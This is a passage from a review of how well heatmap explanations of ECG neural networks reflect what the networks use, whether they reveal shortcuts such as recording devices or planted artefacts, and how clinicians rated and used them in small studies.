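| | Suh and colleagues | Arends and colleagues | Fatima and colleagues |
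|---|---|---|---|
| ECG | About eight seconds, one lead | Median beat, eight leads | Single beat, one lead |
| Alteration | Windows of 64 milliseconds replaced by their average | Single voltages replaced by interpolated values with noise | Highest-ranked 20% removed |
| Measure | Output for the correct class | AUROC across patients | Confidence in the prediction |
| Result for Grad-CAM | Level with the best methods | Weakest of 12 | Reported together with integrated gradients; better than random |

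The same map could look faithful by Fatima and colleagues' measure, which tracks the fall in confidence, and unfaithful by Arends and colleagues' measure, which tracks the fall in AUROC. The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so it doesn't change if confidence falls by 40% in every patient. For example, if the score drops from 0.9 to 0.54 in a patient with the disease and from 0.3 to 0.18 in a patient without it, the first patient still ranks above the second.

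### When the experts and the experiment disagree

Networks that measure a known ECG feature come closest to having a known correct heatmap. In *Evaluating gradient-based explanation methods for neural network ECG analysis using heatmaps*, Storås, Mæland and colleagues (2025) trained a network to predict the intervals and wave heights of an ECG. They applied nine attribution methods to it and evaluated the heatmaps with ratings by medical experts and with a perturbation test.

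Some methods were clearly worse than others, but the best one depended on the measurement. One reason may be that a height depends mostly on one peak, while an interval depends on two edges that can be hundreds of milliseconds apart.

The expert ratings and the perturbation results often disagreed. A network may estimate a measurement such as the PR interval from indirect clues, in which case experts would give a faithful map a low rating, even though they know exactly where the interval starts and ends. The perturbation test may also have been flawed, for the reasons that apply to the test in Utrecht. Either way, expert approval cannot replace an experiment on the network, even for measurements where the ratings should be unusually reliable.

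Storås and colleagues recommend applying several explanation methods to find the most suitable one. That is sensible if developers choose the method using a test fixed in advance. Without such a test, a developer with nine maps of the same ECG can publish the one that best matches textbook descriptions.

### Objections to the Utrecht study

In *From signal to bedside*, Bhardwaj, Vasudev and Jayaraman (2026) respond to Arends and colleagues. They accept the main conclusion and agree that the maps are often closer to noise than to signal. But they point out that the data came from one hospital, all 90 networks had the same architecture, the researchers tuned the methods by rule of thumb, and nobody repeated the analysis on outside data. They therefore leave open whether the instability comes from the attribution methods or partly from this dataset and study design.

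Unstable maps in one large, ordinary collection of ECGs are enough to show that developers cannot assume that maps will be stable. But because the ECGs came from a single hospital, SmoothGrad may not reach 0.82 elsewhere, and Guided Grad-CAM may not come last again.

The architecture could matter a lot for Grad-CAM, because the detail in its heatmaps depends on how much a network compresses the ECG before its last convolutional layer. Transformers, which Bhardwaj and colleagues would like to see tested, have no such layer. But architecture probably doesn't fully explain the conflicting results. Suh and colleagues also used a residual convolutional network with filters seven samples wide, and the same software library for most of the methods, yet Grad-CAM did well in their study. The studies differed much more in the number of leads, the diagnoses and how they altered the ECG.

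The tuning is a weakness, as Arends and colleagues partly concede. They adjusted settings such as the number of samples until the maps stopped visibly changing, and say that no objective criteria for choosing the settings exist yet. This procedure shows that the calculation has converged, but the map may still be wrong. The noise level chosen for SmoothGrad or the reference chosen for integrated gradients can alter a map regardless of the number of samples.

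Arends and colleagues left out some attribution methods, but they think including more would be unlikely to change their conclusions, because they tested the most common ones and the pattern was consistent. The pattern was also similar for diagnoses the networks detected better and worse, so poor network performance does not seem to be the cause.

They advise anyone who still publishes heatmaps to justify the choice of method and validate it on the specific task. Grad-CAM's ranking reversed between the Utrecht study and Suh and colleagues' study, which supports this advice, since a developer who relied on either ranking could have picked one of the worst methods for a new network. A useful check would include maps from an untrained copy of the network and a perturbation test that compares the highlighted points with both random points and the tallest waves.

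## Can a heatmap reveal that a network has learned a shortcut?

A heatmap can expose a shortcut only if the shortcut has a place of its own on the tracing, away from the waves a cardiologist would examine. Of the four main types of ECG shortcut, only local artefacts do:

| Type of shortcut | Examples | What a faithful heatmap would highlight | Would it look wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local artefact | Pacing spikes, bursts of noise, a calibration mark | The artefact | Usually, if the ECG contains the artefact |
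| Diffuse trace of the recording | Device, filter, original sampling rate | The waves that the filter alters most, or points scattered over the whole recording | Rarely |
| Physiology that stands in for the disease | Age, sex, heart rate, drug effects | Ordinary parts of the heartbeat | Rarely |
| Labels written by older software | A diagnosis that a program assigned by a written rule | The waves that the rule measures | No, it would match the textbook |

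*A Conceptual Framework for Establishing Trust in Real World Intelligent Systems* (2021) includes an LRP map that marked a local artefact at the beginning of lead V6, where the patient's breathing had changed the distance between the heart and the electrode. The map showed that the network responded to something irrelevant in one recording. This does not establish that the network had learned a shortcut, because the artefact would also have to be more common in patients with the disease than in those without it, or the reverse. A developer also has to look at recordings that contain the artefact. If 5% of ECGs contain a calibration mark, there is a 60% chance that none of ten randomly chosen maps will come from an ECG with the mark.

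Filters and sampling rates affect every sample, so their effects aren't confined to one part of the ECG. *Explainable AI for Time Series via Virtual Inspection Layers* (2023) partly addresses this by converting LRP scores from time to frequency. The resulting map could reveal that a network relied on mains hum at 50 hertz. It would help less with a filter that smooths the QRS complex, because the steep edges of a normal QRS complex also contain high frequencies.

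Shortcuts that rely on physiology are even harder to recognize, partly because using physiology is not always wrong. Atrial fibrillation becomes more common with age, so a network that estimates age from the P wave will predict atrial fibrillation better than chance at any hospital, but a doctor will learn little more from its prediction than from the patient's age.

A network trained on labels from older software can repeat that software's mistakes. The physicians whom Chiu and colleagues studied, for example, often deleted "anterior infarct" from the program's reports. A network trained on the uncorrected reports would learn to raise many of the same false alarms. Its heatmap would probably highlight the missing R waves in V1 to V3, which are the textbook sign of an anterior infarct. The network would also do well in a test at another hospital with the same software, and only an independent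 diagnosis, such as one from a heart scan, would reveal the problem.

### Two carts

Suppose a hospital records ECGs on two carts, one in the cardiology ward (cart A) and one in a screening clinic (cart B). Each records 1,000 ECGs. On cart A, 300 come from patients with a certain disease, and on cart B, 50 do. A network that detects only which cart was used gives every ECG from cart A a high score and every ECG from cart B a low one. It flags 300 of the 350 cases, a sensitivity of 86%, and clears 950 of the 1,650 other patients, a specificity of 58%.

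To find the AUROC, compare every patient who has the disease with every patient who does not, which makes 350 × 1,650 = 577,500 pairs. In 300 × 950 = 285,000 of them, the patient with the disease comes from cart A and the other from cart B, so the network ranks them correctly. In another 300 × 700 + 50 × 950 = 257,500 pairs, both patients come from the same cart and tie, which counts as half. The AUROC is

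(285,000 + 0.5 × 257,500) / 577,500 = 0.72.

At a hospital with one cart, every pair ties and the AUROC falls to 0.50.

A real network would more likely combine the cart with true signs of the disease, which makes the problem harder to notice. Suppose it ranks patients from the same cart correctly 80% of the time, but places everyone from cart A above everyone from cart B. Replacing 0.5 with 0.8 in the formula gives an AUROC of 0.85. A hospital with one cart would get 0.80, and its doctors might reasonably blame the small drop on differences between patients.

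Now suppose the network recognises cart A because the cart's filter rounds off the edges of the QRS complex. The heatmap highlights the QRS complex. If the disease is left ventricular hypertrophy, a cardiologist would approve of the map, because thick muscle makes the R wave taller. The map would also do well on a perturbation test, since altering the QRS complex destroys the information about the cart and lowers the AUROC. The map is faithful, because the network did use the QRS complex, but it cannot show that the network used the sharpness of the edges rather than the height of the wave.

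Combining datasets can create the same problem on a much larger scale. *Problems and shortcuts in deep learning for screening mammography* (Tsue, Mombourquette and colleagues, 2023) combined 120,112 breast X-ray examinations from the United States, of which 3% showed cancer, with 16,693 from the United Kingdom, of which 34% did. A network that identified only an examination's country of origin would reach an AUROC of 0.77.

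### Device, patient and sex in real ECG data

In *PhysioTRACE*, Mussabayeva, Aimoldin and colleagues (2026) examined a real case similar to the two carts. They used 8,888 ECGs from the PTB-XL collection, all recorded at one site on its two most frequently used devices. On one device, 82% of the ECGs were normal, compared with 29% on the other. The odds of a normal ECG therefore differed by a factor of about 11, so the link between device and diagnosis was stronger than in the imaginary hospital, where the odds of disease differ by a factor of 8.

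They tested two large pretrained networks, ECGFounder and CLEF-Small. They left each network unchanged and trained simple classifiers on its output to separate normal from abnormal ECGs. The ordinary classifier learned from the ECGs as the hospital had collected them. A comparison classifier learned from the same ECGs with weights that removed the link between device and diagnosis. The researchers then weighted the test ECGs so that the link was as strong as in the original data, absent, or reversed. The recordings themselves stayed the same. These are the AUROCs:

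| Network | Classifier | Original link | No link | Reversed link |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ECGFounder | Ordinary | 0.943 | 0.910 | 0.878 |
| ECGFounder | Comparison | 0.936 | 0.914 | 0.895 |
| CLEF-Small | Ordinary | 0.903 | 0.845 | 0.790 |
| CLEF-Small | Comparison | 0.884 | 0.856 | 0.831 |

The comparison classifiers also lost accuracy. Reversing the link gives more weight to abnormal ECGs from the device used mainly for healthy people, and these may show milder disease. Mussabayeva and colleagues therefore count only the ordinary classifier's loss beyond that of the comparison classifiers as reliance on the device. This extra loss was 0.023 for ECGFounder and 0.060 for CLEF-Small. As a check, they tested two devices at another site where the choice of device had almost no link to the diagnosis, and the extra loss was close to zero.

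However, the hardware may not be the cause, because the hospital also used the two devices at different times and for different patients. A classifier that received only the patient's age, sex and year of recording had an extra loss of 0.061, as large as CLEF-Small's. The origin of the labels may matter too. When the researchers kept only ECGs whose diagnosis a person had checked, CLEF-Small's extra loss shrank from 0.060 to 0.006. This could mean that the network had partly learned how the hospital produced its labels, although this smaller group may differ from the rest in other ways.

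A network can also learn to recognise individual patients. Jones and colleagues first divided single heartbeats at random between training and testing, so beats from the same patient appeared in both. The network's average F1 score, which combines sensitivity with the share of positive results that are correct, was 0.85. When they tested the network on five new patients, the score was 0.36.

That comparison exaggerates the fall. The five patients had beats of only four of the eight types, and the 0.36 average counts the missing four as zero. For the four types that did occur, the average fell from 0.92 to 0.72. Most of the loss came from premature atrial beats, whose score dropped from 0.75 to 0.10. These beats can look almost normal, so the network may have relied on what each patient's beats usually looked like. The heatmaps for this type resembled those for normal beats and would not have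 revealed that the network failed on new patients.

A network can use sex as a stand-in for any disease that is more common in men or women. The network that Sangha and colleagues trained on Brazilian ECGs identified sex with an AUROC of 0.90 in German patients and 0.78 in 64 ECGs from a rural American hospital. These results show that the network could detect sex, but not that it used sex in its diagnoses. *Deep Learning Applied to Chest X-Rays* (Jabbour, 2020) found that networks could identify sex with an AUROC of 0.96 and age with one above 0.90. When either was linked to the diagnosis in the training data, the networks tended to exploit it and did poorly on patients for whom the link did not hold.

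### Planting an artefact

Researchers can test explanations against a known answer by planting a shortcut themselves and checking whether the explanations reveal it.

In *Ensuring Medical AI Safety*, Pahde, Wiegand and colleagues (2025) inserted a constant high value into the first second of lead II in half of the PTB-XL recordings with left ventricular hypertrophy, then trained a network to detect 23 conditions. On clean test ECGs, the network almost never reported hypertrophy in patients who did not have it. When they added the artefact to every test ECG, it did so in 43% of these patients.

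Overall accuracy fell only from 96% to 94%. An error rate of 43% on one of 23 conditions lowers the average by only about 0.43/23 = 0.02, so a developer who looked at overall accuracy could miss a serious failure on one diagnosis. The heatmaps were more informative, because LRP placed 48% of its relevance in the first second of a ten-second recording. But this artefact was especially easy to find because it was large, always in the same place and nothing like a heartbeat.

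Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) tested subtler shortcuts in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, and heatmaps did less well. They planted a text tag, a striped pattern or a blurred background in one class of pictures, using X-rays of hands and knees and photographs of dogs. They kept only networks that had clearly learned the shortcut, meaning that adding the artefact to a picture from another class changed the network's answer to the class it was planted in more than 85% of the time. They then computed heatmaps with the plain gradient, SmoothGrad, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation.

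The maps highlighted the tag and the stripes when the picture contained them, but did not reliably reveal the blur, which, like an ECG filter, has no distinct shape. Maps of pictures without the artefact could not conclusively show that anything was wrong. The methods also highlighted the tag in networks that did not rely on it. An ECG heatmap could similarly highlight a pacing spike that the network does not rely on, because attribution methods often favour tall, steep features.

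Adebayo and colleagues also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a machine learning model, whether they would recommend a dog-breed network for use, on a scale from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). People who saw only the predictions of a flawed network gave it a median of 4. Those who also saw SmoothGrad maps, but did not know what the shortcut might be, gave it 3. The maps made them more hesitant but did not lead them to reject the network. The only group with a median below 3 knew about the possible shortcuts and saw results from TCAV, which tests a named property instead of colouring the picture. (Other researchers have shown clinicians deliberately biased models.)

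Adebayo and colleagues caution that their results may not apply to time series. Shortcuts might be easier to spot in a heatmap of an ECG than in one of a photograph, because cardiologists know what each part of the heartbeat should look like. But they might also be harder to spot, because a filter's effect on the QRS complex is less visible than a blurred background.

In a 2022 reply, *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues suggest that the heatmaps contain more information than people can see. For each of three planted artefacts, they trained 100 networks with the shortcut and 100 without it, then trained a classifier to use the heatmaps to tell the two groups apart. On simple drawings, the classifier was right 80% of the time for a small square, 83% for a stripe and 72% for noise spread over the whole picture, compared with 50% for guessing. It often succeeded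 even when the picture did not contain the artefact.

This method is hard to use in practice because the classifier learned from networks that Cardozo and colleagues had already labelled as flawed or sound for that artefact. A hospital has only one network and does not know which shortcut to plant in the training examples.

### Finding a shortcut without looking at single maps

Developers most often look for shortcuts by testing the network at another hospital, but this works only if the shortcut fails there. *Tutorial on the development of AI models for medical image analysis* (2022) notes that data from elsewhere only sometimes reveal shortcuts. The network in the two-cart example will still score 0.72 if the second hospital also keeps one cart in the cardiology ward and another in the screening clinic, and each cart has the same filters as its counterpart at the first hospital.

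A fall in performance can have causes other than a shortcut. Sangha and colleagues' network for ECG images kept almost all of its accuracy abroad, with an average AUROC of 0.99 in Brazil and 0.98 in Germany. A second network, which read the voltages directly, fell from 0.93 to 0.86 for first-degree atrioventricular block. A shortcut could explain that drop, but so could differences in equipment, patients or the labelling of slightly long PR intervals.

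Comparing subgroups is more direct. In the two-cart example, computing the AUROC separately for each cart gives 0.50 for both and exposes the shortcut without a heatmap. Tsue and colleagues used a similar approach for mammograms. They checked how common cancer was for each scanner and dataset, compared the network's scores between them, and measured its performance separately on cases where the suspected shortcut gave the right answer and cases where it gave the wrong one. These checks require someone to have suspected the attribute and recorded it, and many ECG collections lack a record of which filter was on.

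Another check is to train a simple classifier to predict the device from the network's inner features. If the classifier fails, the features probably contain little information about the device, at least in a simple form. If it succeeds, the network may still not use that information. In the PTB-XL data, Mussabayeva and colleagues compared only ECGs with the same diagnosis and could identify the device from ECGFounder's features with an AUROC of 0.96 and from CLEF-Small's with 0.90, yet CLEF-Small relied on the device more than twice as much as ECGFounder did. They found a similar mismatch for recording sites. The network with the least information about the site performed worst at new sites, while one of those with the most performed well.

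Heatmaps are more useful in large numbers. Wagner and colleagues propose averaging them over patients to audit a network. *Finding and Removing Clever Hans* (2019) used spectral relevance analysis, which clusters similar heatmaps so that a person can inspect a few groups instead of thousands of maps. In an experiment with planted colours, the method revealed most of the artefacts, but not every one that a network had learned.

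Clustering ordinary heatmaps reveals an artefact only if it appears in roughly the same place each time. In Pahde and colleagues' study of skin photographs, pictures with a black circle around the edge formed a cluster, but pictures with rulers, which can lie anywhere, did not. The pictures with rulers did form a cluster when the researchers used relevance scores from an inner layer, where a feature can have a similar score wherever it appears. A burst of noise at a random moment in an ECG should cause the same problem, and inner-layer scores might solve it too.

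Pahde and colleagues also clustered inner-layer scores for their ECGs. The recordings with the planted artefact formed a group, but a search for outliers would have missed it, because half of the hypertrophy recordings contained the artefact and relying on it was normal for this network. The researchers found it by examining the typical groups too. One group covered 50% of the recordings, the same share they had altered, and two of the network's units responded mainly to the artefact. A person still had to recognise that a flat, high first second was not a sign of hypertrophy.

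### Removing a shortcut

The simplest remedy is to change the training data. Tsue and colleagues removed the text markers from mammograms and balanced their datasets. Sangha and colleagues trained on four page layouts, two of them with the leads in unusual positions, so that their network could not depend on where a lead appeared on the page.

For the two carts, a developer could give each ECG a weight. On cart A, each patient with the disease would count as 0.58 of a patient and each patient without it as 1.18. On cart B, the weights would be 3.5 and 0.87. Each cart would then have the equivalent of 175 cases and 825 other patients, so recognising the cart would no longer help the network predict the disease. But the 50 cases from cart B would make up half the total weight given to cases, so any peculiarities they share would have a large effect.

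If retraining from scratch is too expensive, developers can try to repair the finished network. Pahde and colleagues compared several repairs on the ECG network with the planted artefact. One used the heatmap directly, by training the network further with a penalty for large gradients at the artefact. The others first found the direction in an inner layer that corresponded to the artefact, then either penalised the network for responding to that direction or removed it from the layer's output.

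| Repair | False reports of hypertrophy when every ECG has the artefact | Relevance in the first second |
|---|---|---|
| None | 43% | 48% |
| Penalty on gradients at the artefact | 32% | 57% |
| Penalty on the inner direction | 9% | 26% |
| Deletion of the inner direction | 2% | 28% |

All three repairs left accuracy on clean ECGs at 96%, but the heatmap did not reliably show whether they had worked. The gradient penalty reduced false reports, even though the share of relevance on the artefact rose. Deleting the inner direction nearly eliminated false reports, but more than a quarter of the relevance remained in the first second. Adding the artefact to new ECGs and counting the errors is therefore a better way to judge a repair.

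Working on an inner layer can also repair diffuse shortcuts, which have no location to mark on a heatmap. Pahde and colleagues created one by brightening some chest X-rays of patients with enlarged hearts. One network's accuracy was 81% on unaltered images but fell to 44% when every test image was brightened. Penalising the network's use of the inner-layer direction that represented brightness raised accuracy on the brightened images to 79%. Deleting the direction raised it to 76% but lowered accuracy on unaltered images to 72%, apparently because the direction also carried useful information.

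Mussabayeva and colleagues found the same problem with real ECG devices. They deleted one direction linked to the device from each network's output and accepted this repair only if it worked better than deleting any of 100 random directions and lowered AUROC by no more than 0.01. For ECGFounder, the repair removed 91% of the extra loss and lowered AUROC by 0.004. For CLEF-Small, it removed 63% but lowered AUROC by 0.039, so they rejected it. The direction that identified the device in CLEF-Small also helped to distinguish normal from abnormal ECGs.

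## What do clinicians say about the explanations they are shown?

Salih and colleagues found that few researchers who explain heart-disease models ask clinicians what they think of the explanations. The ECG studies in which researchers did ask are small, mostly with between two and 23 participants, and the clinicians' answers range from warm approval to outright rejection.

### Ratings for 100 patients with chest pain

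Riek, Gokhale and colleagues (2024), in *Clinical usability of deep learning-based saliency maps for occlusion myocardial infarction identification*, asked three clinicians to review 100 ECGs from patients with chest pain. An occlusion myocardial infarction is a heart attack in which a coronary artery is completely blocked. For each patient, the clinicians first read the plain ECG and judged how likely a blocked artery was. They then looked at a heatmap from a convolutional network trained to detect blocked arteries, and gave ratings from −3 to +3:

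| What the clinicians rated | Average | Standard deviation |
|---|---|---|
| Clinical relevance of the heatmap | 0.96 | 0.92 |
| Helpfulness in identifying or ruling out a blocked artery | 0.66 | 0.98 |
| Confidence in the network's prediction | 1.71 | 0.56 |

The clinicians had more confidence in the predictions than the heatmaps seem to justify. They had already read each ECG themselves, so they could have felt confident whenever the network agreed with them, whatever they thought of the heatmap. They also gave all three ratings after seeing the heatmap, so the ratings cannot show whether it raised or lowered their confidence.

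The low score for helpfulness may partly reflect the clinicians' own skill. Their combined readings reached an AUROC of 0.855, close to the network's 0.872, which left little room for the maps to help. Less experienced readers might find the same maps more helpful, but might also be slower to notice a misleading one.

The clinicians remarked that the maps often emphasised leads I and aVL even when other leads had obvious ST changes. Riek and colleagues think the network's design contributed to this, because some of its convolutional layers combine signals across the twelve leads. Suppose such a layer adds up the leads and gives aVL three times the weight of V2. The plain gradient would then tend to be three times as large in aVL for every patient, including one whose ST elevation was entirely in V2. The map would correctly show the network's sensitivity, but it would draw the clinician's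 attention to aVL instead of the lead with the ST elevation.

Some of the colour in aVL may also have been more reasonable than it looked, because an ST change in lead III also alters aVL. This cannot explain why aVL was coloured when the obvious changes were in the chest leads.

Clinicians' ratings are also an imperfect standard for this disease. Riek and colleagues state in their work on ECG-SMART-NET that two thirds of blocked arteries are difficult to identify by eye on a twelve-lead ECG. If a map highlights a faint but real sign that the clinician cannot see, the clinician will probably rate it as irrelevant.

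### A task that doctors cannot do

That problem is greatest when the network predicts something that doctors cannot read from an ECG. Storås, Andersen and colleagues (2023), in *Usefulness of Heat Map Explanations for Deep-Learning-Based Electrocardiogram Analysis*, trained a network to predict a patient's sex and explained its predictions with Grad-CAM heat maps. They showed the maps to two practising physicians with experience in general practice, internal medicine, diabetes and endocrinology. The physicians looked most closely at the maps of the 15 normal ECGs for which the network's predictions were most certain. Each wrote down their impressions without knowing the patient's sex, and the two then agreed on a joint view.

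Neither physician could find a waveform feature that consistently matched the highlighted areas. They had expected the map to mark the same part of every QRS complex, because that is how they read an ECG, but the colours usually differed from beat to beat. Their confidence in the network fell, and they asked instead for the predicted probabilities and the make-up of the data, which a heatmap does not show.

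The maps did not consistently highlight the downslope of the R wave, which Hicks and colleagues had proposed as a marker of sex after using the same attribution method. One possible reason is that Storås and colleagues gave their network ten seconds of ECG instead of a median beat, which may have spread the colour over many beats. The network's last convolutional layer also had only five positions, each covering two seconds, so the researchers took the maps from the layer before it. Even the maps from that layer may have been too coarse to mark a slope that lasts a few hundredths of a second.

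Storås and colleagues conclude that, in their setting, such heatmaps give doctors no meaningful information and are not useful in the clinic. A study of two physicians and one network is weak evidence about clinical use, especially since the network predicted patients' sex, which doctors do not need an ECG to learn. The fall in confidence was not necessarily bad, because the network was right for only 74% of the test ECGs, and guessing would have been right for about half.

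Doctors had similar difficulty with ECG age, the age that a network estimates from the recording. In *Deep neural network-estimated electrocardiographic age as a mortality predictor*, three doctors compared 134 pairs of ECGs from people of the same age. In each pair, the network had judged one person more than eight years older than their real age and the other more than eight years younger. The doctors' majority vote on which person the network had judged older was not significantly better than chance. Their accuracy was 64.4% before the researchers began telling them the answers and 45.5% afterwards. Doctors who cannot see the difference between two ECGs cannot judge whether a heatmap is right, even if they can say whether it makes sense to them.

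### Coloured heartbeats and textbook rules

Doctors have rules for classifying single heartbeats, which can make them more critical of the explanations they are shown. In a small 2021 study, *Interpretable Heartbeat Classification using Local Model-Agnostic Explanations on ECGs*, Neves, Folgado and colleagues had three readers each classify 20 heartbeats as normal or as one of three abnormal types. The readers then saw each beat with coloured attribution scores and could change their answer. After being shown the correct class, they rated how useful the colours had been, from 0 (detrimental) to 5 (very useful).

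| Reader | Average time per ECG | Correct before seeing colours | Average usefulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cardiologist with more than 15 years' experience | 69 seconds | 70% | 1.6 |
| Resident training in geriatrics | 157 seconds | 65% | 1.4 |
| Recent medical graduate | About 6 minutes | 80% | 3.1 |

The graduate treated the study as an exercise and consulted textbooks, while the cardiologist read the beats at a glance, as in a real consultation. The readers who worked closer to clinical speed found the colours least useful. At the end, all three readers rated the explanations 2 out of 5 overall.

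The cardiologist explained the low marks by saying that reading an ECG mainly means applying clear rules, usually to a longer strip and with knowledge of the patient's history. The graduate noticed that the colours did not highlight the features those rules rely on. One example is the fusion beat, in which a normal impulse and one from the ventricles activate the ventricles together. Doctors recognise it by comparing the timing of its waves with that of the patient's other beats, but the colours highlighted other parts of the trace.

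Neves and colleagues respond by distinguishing explanations that give the doctor reasons to believe a diagnosis is true from those that show why the system chose it. They regard coloured scores as the second kind. A cardiologist looking for evidence of a fusion beat may therefore reject a map that faithfully shows what the network used. They also conjecture that the colours might mark real features that the human eye misses.

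The order of the questions affects these ratings. The readers already knew the correct class when they rated the explanations, so they could mark down one that had misled them, and the cardiologist gave the misleading one a 0. A doctor treating a patient has to decide whether to believe the colours before anyone knows the diagnosis.

### Heatmaps or altered ECGs?

Some researchers have asked people to choose between types of explanation. They usually compare the heatmap with a counterfactual ECG, which is the patient's ECG minimally altered to change the network's prediction. In Beck and John's needs assessment, five clinical professionals compared an illustration of each for an abnormal heartbeat. The heatmap coloured the important stretches red and the unimportant ones green. The counterfactual illustration showed three curves: the measured beat, a version altered so that the network classified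 it as normal, and an average beat of the predicted type.

All five clinicians preferred the heatmap. Several said the picture with three curves was unclear because its abnormal beat looked unrealistic, and one expected it to become chaotic with several leads. These objections are as much about the drawing as the idea, so a better drawing might have changed some of their minds.

Mozolewski, Bayrak and colleagues (2025), in *From Prototypes to Sparse ECG Explanations*, got a different answer by offering different choices. They interviewed three practitioners with between three and more than 40 years of ECG experience. All three favoured a single counterfactual ECG with the important regions highlighted, which they found less tiring than seeing several at once. They were concerned when an alteration that made a normal ECG show a heart attack changed chest leads that did not match any known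 location of heart damage. But they also said some unexpected highlights had drawn their attention to subtle features they might have overlooked. One wanted a brief reason in the emergency department and several counterfactuals in a specialist clinic.

People with a simpler task were the most enthusiastic about heatmaps. *Towards the Use of Saliency Maps for Explaining Low-Quality Electrocardiograms* (Lucic, Ahmad and colleagues, 2022) reports interviews with four technicians, three developers and two executives at a Brazilian telemedicine company. The company's network detects recordings too poor for a doctor to read, so that the technician can repeat them before the patient leaves. All nine found the heatmaps useful, and almost all thought they were the best choice for technicians. They thought counterfactual ECGs could help too, especially alongside a heatmap. Lucic and colleagues recommend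 using counterfactual ECGs to train technicians.

A heatmap helps a technician who needs to repeat a recording by showing where it went wrong. A cardiologist also needs to know what is abnormal about the highlighted wave. However, the nine participants worked for the company building the system, which may have made them more favourable towards it.

Ratings of altered ECGs can also reveal faults that a simple preference would miss. In *UniCoMTE*, Li, Sencan and colleagues (2025) replaced parts of abnormal ECGs with parts of other patients' recordings until the network's answer changed. Medical experts then rated how far each result made the diagnostic criteria more apparent, from 1 (misleading) to 5 (very helpful). The average rating was 3.69, ranging from 3.11 for sinus bradycardia, a slow but otherwise normal rhythm, to 4.04 for right bundle branch block.

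Only four of the ECGs received mostly negative ratings, and three of those concerned sinus bradycardia. In two of the three, the supposedly normal version had changed the network's answer but still had a heart rate of about 50 beats per minute, which the experts could see at once was too slow. These examples are useful because they show where the network and the doctors differ on what is normal. But Li and colleagues had asked whether an explanation clarified the diagnostic criteria, so an altered ECG that accurately exposed a fault in the network would get a low score.

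### Accuracy before explanation

Interviews suggest that clinicians who like a visual aid do not necessarily want an explanation. For *Contrasting attitudes towards current and future artificial intelligence applications for computerised interpretation* (2025), Hughes-Noehrer, Channer and colleagues interviewed 23 clinicians in the United Kingdom, including cardiologists, emergency doctors, anaesthetists and general practitioners. Most distrusted the ECG software they already had, and some had learned early in their training to ignore it.

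The researchers showed clinicians ECGs coloured by a program that follows written rules. Cool colours meant a normal QT interval and warm colours a prolonged one. The colours showed a measurement that the clinicians could check, unlike a neural network's heatmap. The clinicians liked the display, but most did not mind whether they could understand how a future system reached its answer, as long as it was highly accurate. One emergency doctor preferred to know less because there was already too much to take in. A few clinicians wanted explanations so that they could learn a system's weaknesses.

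One clinician feared that using colour to draw attention to one area would lead clinicians to neglect another. A second felt that highlighting showed that the system had spotted something, which "automatically adds weight" to its conclusion. A heatmap from a neural network would add the same weight even if it did not reflect how the network reached its conclusion.

The clinicians were considering a hypothetical system when they expressed a preference for accuracy. Hughes-Noehrer and colleagues did not have them work with an accurate network that provided no explanations, and clinicians might want an explanation the first time such a network's output contradicted their judgment.

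### Eleven of twelve cardiologists

The most favourable result comes from a survey about written explanations. Khalid, Hussain and colleagues (2026), in *Lightweight and interpretable edge intelligence AI with intrusion detection*, built a system that classifies heartbeats and explains each result in a short report. The system calculates SHAP values, and a large language model turns the highest ones into text. One report attributes an abnormal result mainly to a QRS complex of 162 milliseconds and an inverted T wave.

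Twelve cardiologists read reports on normal and abnormal beats and responded to five statements:

| Statement | Agreed |
|---|---|
| The explanation of a normal beat is plausible | 11 of 12 |
| The explanation of an abnormal beat is clear | 10 of 12 |
| The report increases trust | 11 of 12 |
| The report provides new clinical insights | 7 of 12 |
| I would be comfortable using the system as a diagnostic aid | 9 of 12 |

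This result does not apply to heatmaps of neural networks. The system uses decision trees and 40 calculated features, many of which cardiologists already know, such as QRS duration. Its reports can therefore give a feature's name and value, whereas a heatmap of raw voltages could only colour the QRS complex.

The survey also made agreement easy. All five statements favoured the system, and both example reports that Khalid and colleagues published explain correct predictions. A fluent report that cited a wide QRS complex might have increased trust just as much if the diagnosis had been wrong. Khalid and colleagues describe the survey as early feedback and say it does not establish any effect on diagnosis.

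### How far ratings can be trusted

Even unanimous answers are weak evidence when few people give them. For 11 out of 12 participants, Khalid and colleagues calculate a 95% confidence interval of 61.5% to 99.8%. The same method gives 48% to 100% when all five people agree, as in Beck and John's survey, and 29% to 100% when all three do. These ranges assume that the participants were a random sample of clinicians. Most studies recruited people who were easy to reach, so the real uncertainty is larger. Adding more ECGs does not make up for having few participants, because 300 ratings from three clinicians still represent three people's opinions.

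Developers usually choose the examples too, and explanations tend to look better on clear cases or confident predictions. The physicians' negative verdict on the sex-prediction maps is more striking because they were shown the network's most confident predictions.

People can also like an explanation without making better decisions. In Neves and colleagues' study, the graduate scored the colours nearly twice as high as the cardiologist did, but corrected only one of 20 answers after seeing them. Across all three readers, five answers changed, one for the better and two for the worse.

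Another weakness of asking whether a report "increases trust" is that participants have to estimate a change in their own attitude. *Painting the black box white* (2022), an experiment with 20 ECG cases, measured trust more directly by asking participants about it before and after they used the system. By design, 40% of the explanations were wrong or did not fully fit the case, so approval of every explanation would have been a sign that the readers were not checking them.

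## Do explanations help clinicians read ECGs better or catch the network's errors?

A reader study can show whether heatmaps improve clinicians' diagnoses, which asking clinicians for their opinions cannot. In a reader study, clinicians interpret a fixed set of ECGs under different conditions, and researchers compare their answers with the known diagnoses. The largest such study of ECG explanations used texts written by a cardiologist instead of heatmaps, and it found no significant gain in accuracy. Two research groups have planned trials of heatmaps but have not published results. Companies already sell heatmap products, such as Powerful Medical's *ECGxplain™*, which shades the important parts of an ECG for triage nurses, emergency physicians and cardiologists.

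### Twenty ECGs and a simulated adviser

Cabitza, Campagner and colleagues (2023), in *Rams, Hounds and White Boxes*, asked 25 cardiology residents and 19 specialists in Siena to diagnose 20 ECGs with help from what appeared to be an AI system. The researchers had simulated the system and set its diagnosis to be right for 14 ECGs and wrong for six. Each diagnosis came with a short written explanation, such as absent P waves and irregular QRS complexes for an ECG labelled atrial fibrillation. The clinicians thought the system had generated these explanations, but a cardiologist had written them and had made 40% of them incorrect or not fully relevant to the case.

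The researchers randomly assigned the readers to two groups. In the first, 21 readers diagnosed each ECG unaided. They could revise their diagnosis after seeing the adviser's, and they gave a final answer after seeing the explanation. The other 23 readers saw the ECG and the adviser's diagnosis together, gave their own diagnosis, and could change it after reading the explanation.

| Group | Stage | Novices correct | Experts correct |
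|---|---|---|---|
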